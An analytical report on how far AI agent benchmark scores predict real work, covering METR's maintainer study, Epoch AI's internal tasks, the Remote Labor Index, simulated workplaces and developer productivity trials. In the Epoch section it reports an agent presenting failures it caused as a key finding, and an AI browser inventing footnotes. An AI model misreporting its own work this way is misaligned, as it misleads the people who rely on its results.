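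The 296 patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR used the other 31 to check whether good patches were failing the tests, and found only one such case among 27 tasks. In its main analysis, it therefore assumed the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human-written reference patches, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To account for this inconsistency among reviewers, METR divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68. An agent with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

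Adjusted merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and wrote a patch the maintainers would merge on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The gap is much too large to be due to chance, and it appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Its exact size is less certain, partly because the 68% figure comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's margin of error leaves out this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which are in the projects' public history. If that made them more lenient, the adjusted gap is too wide.

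Some rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, which the tests should ideally have caught. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to measure. GPT-5 did much worse than Anthropic's models on this kind of quality. METR got a similar result when it counted any patch the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, so the rejections weren't only about finishing touches. About 85% of the human patches cleared the 80% threshold.

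Test scores also rose faster than merge rates, by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence for this is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level. Among only the models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

Even a real difference of that size wouldn't mean that passing patches were getting worse. METR's adjusted and unadjusted results imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted merge rates by about 18. If the maintainers had always accepted the same fraction of passing patches, merge rates would still have risen more slowly than test scores, by about 16 points a year.

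METR's most important caveat is that each agent had one attempt and never saw a review, whereas a human contributor usually receives comments and submits an improved version. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. Some other conditions were also unrealistic, since the reviewers had no automatic checks to run, all the patches came from one harness, and the newest model was already several months old. In the agents' favour, METR removed leftover debugging files and told reviewers not to expect new tests.

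The study mainly tests whether the level of a benchmark score predicts real work. It shows that a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean a project could merge the agent's first attempt at 60% of its issues.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on work its own staff do. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

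Work by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of Epoch's written requirements, the highest score of the models tested. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that this is still a failing mark, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if an employee had submitted it. The unmet 35% may also include the hardest parts of the job. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An experiment like this could satisfy many items on a checklist and still mislead someone who trusted its conclusion.

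The models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 had many examples to learn from but still crammed so much into the chart that it was hard to read.

In November, Hong tested six models, including newer ones from both companies, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met Epoch's standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale.

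This is a small test at one organisation, which wrote its own standard. The tasks also change as models improve. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that job. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average score on the remaining tasks will understate how much of its work models can take over.

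### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, such as making a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects that pass.

When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent passed six of the projects (2.5%). According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about twice Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, or about 99 projects.

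Some of the rise comes from better set-ups. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By the time of the Fable 5 test, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved it or the budget ran out. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% with more time and better software. Most of the rise since then therefore probably reflects better models.

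These projects are closer to real work than most benchmark tasks, since clients paid an average of about $600 for them. They are still a narrow sample, because evaluators had to be able to see or hear the results, and most involve design, video, audio or 3D modelling. The agent also receives a complete brief and all the files it needs, so the index leaves out the work of finding out what the client wants, which might take a freelancer several exchanges.

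Brand and Burnham compare the index with two other tests of economically valuable work. APEX-Agents uses tasks that professionals created, while OpenAI's GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Average human time | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
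| GDPval | Mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% (as good as an expert's work, or better) |

Someone who had seen only one of these scores could have concluded either that AI was nearly useless for professional work or that it had almost caught up with experts. The time people need for the tasks doesn't explain the difference, because the best score was much higher on GDPval's seven-hour tasks than on APEX-Agents' two-hour ones. APEX-Agents may be harder partly because its folders contain duplicate files and unrelated projects, while GDPval supplies only what the task requires.

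In the Remote Labor Index, too, agents were no less successful on projects that took people longer. Current models finish some long coding and digital art projects in minutes but fail at jobs that a skilled person can do quickly, such as transcribing music. A time horizon measured on software tasks therefore can't predict which freelance projects an agent will complete.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that GDPval has already failed as an early sign of automation, because models reached parity with experts while AI's effect on the economy remained small. This is reasonable evidence against reading 74% as the share of professional work that AI can do, but weaker evidence about the models' ability, since companies need time to adopt new tools and reorganise work around them.

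### Research tasks at OpenAI

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports how OpenAI's agents did on work that its staff wanted done anyway. It estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so the 46% depends on OpenAI's mix of tasks. The same agents would succeed far less often for a team that mostly needed serving code than for one that mostly needed monitoring, and no single benchmark score could predict both results.

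On METR's time-horizon tasks, the best recent models reportedly succeed half the time at jobs that take a person about a working week. On OpenAI's own research tasks, agents succeeded close to half the time at jobs of two to four hours, which is more than ten times shorter. The tenfold figure is imprecise because the models, graders and kinds of work differ, but the gap is large for what seems to be similar work.

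The rates of improvement are much closer. In METR's formula, the logarithm of the odds of success falls by $\beta$ for each doubling of task length, and GPT-5's published horizons imply a $\beta$ of about 0.57. If the same value holds for OpenAI's tasks, going from 23% to 46% at a fixed length corresponds to

$$\frac{\ln(0.46/0.54)-\ln(0.23/0.77)}{0.57}\approx1.8$$

doublings of the time horizon. Over seven months, this is one doubling every 3.8 months, compared with the 3.6 months recently reported for METR's tasks. The match is partly luck, since a $\beta$ of 0.4 would give 2.7 months and 0.8 would give 5.3. Researchers may also have handed over different tasks in October than in March. If they gave the agents harder work as the models improved, the success rate understates the progress.

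Epoch AI cites a similar pattern for tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking. METR's time horizons for these tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than its main ones but grew at about the same rate, which was then roughly two doublings a year. So benchmarks may be a better guide to how fast agents are improving than to what they can already do, at least for work that resembles the benchmark.

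### Simulated workplaces

Real jobs are expensive to grade, so some researchers build simulated companies where the agent has to keep up with messages, rules and colleagues. In SWE-CoWork, a simulated workplace with software assignments, agents passed about 63% of the target tests but completed under 8% of the assignments.

All-or-nothing grading produces the gap, as it does with HarveyAI-Lab's legal tasks. If each assignment had six independent requirements and the agent met each one 63% of the time, it would complete $0.63^6$, or 6%, of the assignments. If it instead passed either all or none of each assignment's tests, it would complete 63% of the assignments. The actual result is close to 6%, so the failures must be spread over nearly all the assignments.

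The formula for WebShop's partial credit shows how good the incomplete work was. If every assignment counts equally and 8% were complete, the rest passed an average of

$$\frac{0.63-0.08}{1-0.08}\approx60\%$$

of their tests. Someone willing to finish the work might find this useful, though the remaining 40% could easily contain the difficult part. For an employer who wanted to hand over the assignment and forget about it, the 8% is the relevant number.

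ORGWorld also grades all or nothing, passing an agent only if it meets every responsibility and never does anything prohibited. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), the benchmark has 56 simulated companies, each with nine workplace systems, a 29-document handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. Over a nine-hour day, the agent has to answer routine requests while it moves a larger project forward, and new tasks can arrive at any time.

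Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Of the other 16 models, 13 completed less than 20%. All-or-nothing grading widens differences like these, much as compounding errors do on long tasks. If a workday had ten independent responsibilities, an agent that met each one 96.4% of the time would pass 69% of the days, while an agent that met each one 85% of the time would pass 20%.

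This stretching is realistic if one mistake makes the whole day's work a failure. Leaking a salary file might, but most employees forget something now and then without their manager counting the day as a failure. Fable 5.2's 69.6% therefore can't be read as the share of office work the model could take over, and it could underestimate or overestimate the model's usefulness.

Simulated colleagues are another weakness. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a similar benchmark with 100 tasks, acknowledges that its colleagues are language models and may be more patient and cooperative than people. Each task covers a single day in a small organisation, and the agent uses software tools instead of clicking through applications. A language model grades the work, and the errors the researchers found in its verdicts were lenient. All of this could make the scores higher than the same agents would get in a real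 office. But the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, which makes the benchmark harder than an ordinary workday.

### Do people work faster with agents?

A company may care more about how much an agent helps its employees get done than about how many jobs the agent completes alone. METR's 2025 trial compared how long experienced open-source developers took to complete tasks with and without AI tools. They took about 20% longer with the tools.

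At the time, the best models could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, so many people expected AI to speed developers up. Bowley (2026) notes in *METR’s developer productivity research* that the developers themselves believed AI had made them faster.

A simple calculation shows how an agent that often succeeds can still waste time. Suppose a job takes a developer time $w$, checking the agent's attempt takes $v$, and the agent succeeds with probability $q$. If the developer has to start again after a failure, the expected time with the agent is $v+(1-q)w$. This is shorter than $w$ only if

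$$q>\frac{v}{w}$$

If developers discard failed attempts, an agent that succeeds half the time saves time only if checking its work takes less than half as long as doing the job. Experienced developers write small fixes quickly in code they know well, so checking can easily take more than half as long. The same agent might save hours for someone new to the project. In practice, developers can repair a failed attempt, which helps, or overlook its mistakes, which creates more work later.

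METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) conclude in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data don't give a reliable estimate. The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for some of their tasks, and so refused to take part.

Their absence probably makes AI look less useful than it is. If half of all developers would save 50% of their time with AI and the rest would save nothing, the average saving would be 25%. But if everyone in the first group stayed away, the experiment would find no saving. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people. It also couldn't measure time well when a developer ran several agents at once. METR (2026) adds that some developers now choose different kinds of tasks when they have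 agents, so the tasks in the study may not match those outside it.

Bowley rightly objects to posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity gain, since METR itself doesn't trust the estimate. But the same problem means we can't use the 2025 slowdown to describe current tools. The new data lacked the developers most likely to benefit, and the old trial used models from early 2025.

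Surveys include those developers but rely on self-reports. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the effect, and the 2025 trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up.

The METR (2026) survey separates speed from value, which it defines as what a worker's team or leadership would find valuable. The distinction matters when people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. If an agent takes an hour to build a dashboard that would have taken a week, the speed-up is enormous, but the gain in value is much smaller if nobody needed the dashboard enough to spend a week on it.

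METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a design that avoids the main problem with the follow-up trial. Every participant gets an AI model and the same task, so nobody has to work without AI or gets to choose tasks that suit the model. The researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model.

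Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This supports the models' ranking on the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects and Opus 4.6 completed 4.17%, though the set-ups differed somewhat. The speed-up was smaller than the nearly fourfold difference in completed projects, but scores and speed-ups are different quantities and don't necessarily rise in proportion.

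The pilot covers one task, and it can't show how much either model helps compared with working alone. The task's result can also be measured with a clock, which makes it much more like a benchmark than tasks such as designing a study or deciding which script is worth speeding up.

Newsroom America mentions a November 2026 study in which METR claims that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The published version is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

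### Vague requests and second chances

Scores tend to overstate usefulness when nobody has written down exactly what they want, or when people judge the result. In Deng and Da's experiment with SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5's score fell by two-thirds without the added requirements. Unfair tests explain part of that drop, but it suggests how much clear instructions can matter. *RealSWE* (2026) rewrites coding tasks to look more like real users' requests, varying the phrasing and the amount of information. Realistic requests could change measured performance substantially. The most useful details were what the software should do and why the user wanted the change.

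This gives developers an easy way to get better results from the same agent. It also limits how far a benchmark score applies to people who write short, careless requests, as most people sometimes do.

Benchmark scores can also understate an agent's usefulness, because most benchmarks leave out feedback from people. If 33% of an agent's first patches are mergeable, and it fixes half of the others after a reviewer comments on them, about 67% end up mergeable. The project would then get more from the agent than the one-attempt score suggests, provided that writing the comments takes less time than fixing the code.

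*SWE-Together* (2026) tests agents under these conditions by reconstructing real sessions between users and coding agents. A simulated user with the original user's aims clarifies the goal or corrects the agent, depending on its progress. The benchmark measures how often the final code is right and how many corrections the agent needed. Stronger agents generally succeeded more often with fewer corrections. Both measures matter because an agent that gets everything right after 20 corrections may be less useful than one that fails occasionally but otherwise needs no attention.

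Feedback doesn't always fix an agent's poor work. In Epoch AI's first trial, in February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article about forecasts of AI progress. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions. Ho gave it about 40 comments over two rounds, and Claude fixed some problems but introduced others. Ho would have preferred to rewrite the whole article. In another task, an AI browser copied the text of an article into a newsletter but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor was over the button that would have published the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

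Supervision helps most when mistakes are easy to spot and correct. An agent can use a failing test to locate a mistake, but it may not learn what an editor wants from 40 comments on an article.

### Do rankings carry over?

Few studies measure how closely models' benchmark scores track their results on real work. Brand and Burnham expect progress on tests like GDPval to go along with practical usefulness, mainly for isolated tasks, but this is a judgement about the tests' design. Measuring the relationship would require running the same models, in the same harnesses, on a benchmark and a reasonably large set of real jobs.

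METR's maintainer study comes close for five models. Its appendix gives two time horizons for each model on the SWE-bench Verified tasks, one based on the tests and one on the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
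| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5 ranks first on both measures. GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers, probably because of its poor code quality. The rank correlation between the columns is about 0.46, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With only five models, this is weak evidence either for or against the tests' ranking, since unrelated rankings would produce a correlation that high about a quarter of the time. METR warns that these horizons are unstable because the benchmark has so few long tasks, and it considers only the large drop in level reliable.

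The Center for AI Safety measured a stronger correlation when it compared two ways of grading the same freelance work. It built an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would, and adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older models, which had passed 3.3% of the projects. The judge then graded two newer models:

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
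| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Across all the models, the judge's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.90. But the judge overstated the newer models' performance by more than a factor of two, and it would have overstated their improvement too, showing a rise from about 3% to 19% rather than to 8%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge that doesn't open the 3D model in the right software will miss this. The Center for AI Safety therefore considers automatic grading useful for tracking relative progress, but not for estimating how much work AI can do.

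Rankings from ordinary benchmarks also seem to match rankings on real work when the models are far apart. Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench and passed about twice as many freelance projects. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index with 169 points, and both score about 21% on the Remote Labor Index in Anthropic's table. These are only a few comparisons, and in some the models had different harnesses or budgets.

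Small leads are less dependable. Fable 5.1 was three points behind GPT-6 Astra on the same index, but the two performed about equally on Epoch AI's own tasks. An employer choosing between models that close would learn more from trying both on a dozen of its own jobs than from more precise benchmark scores.
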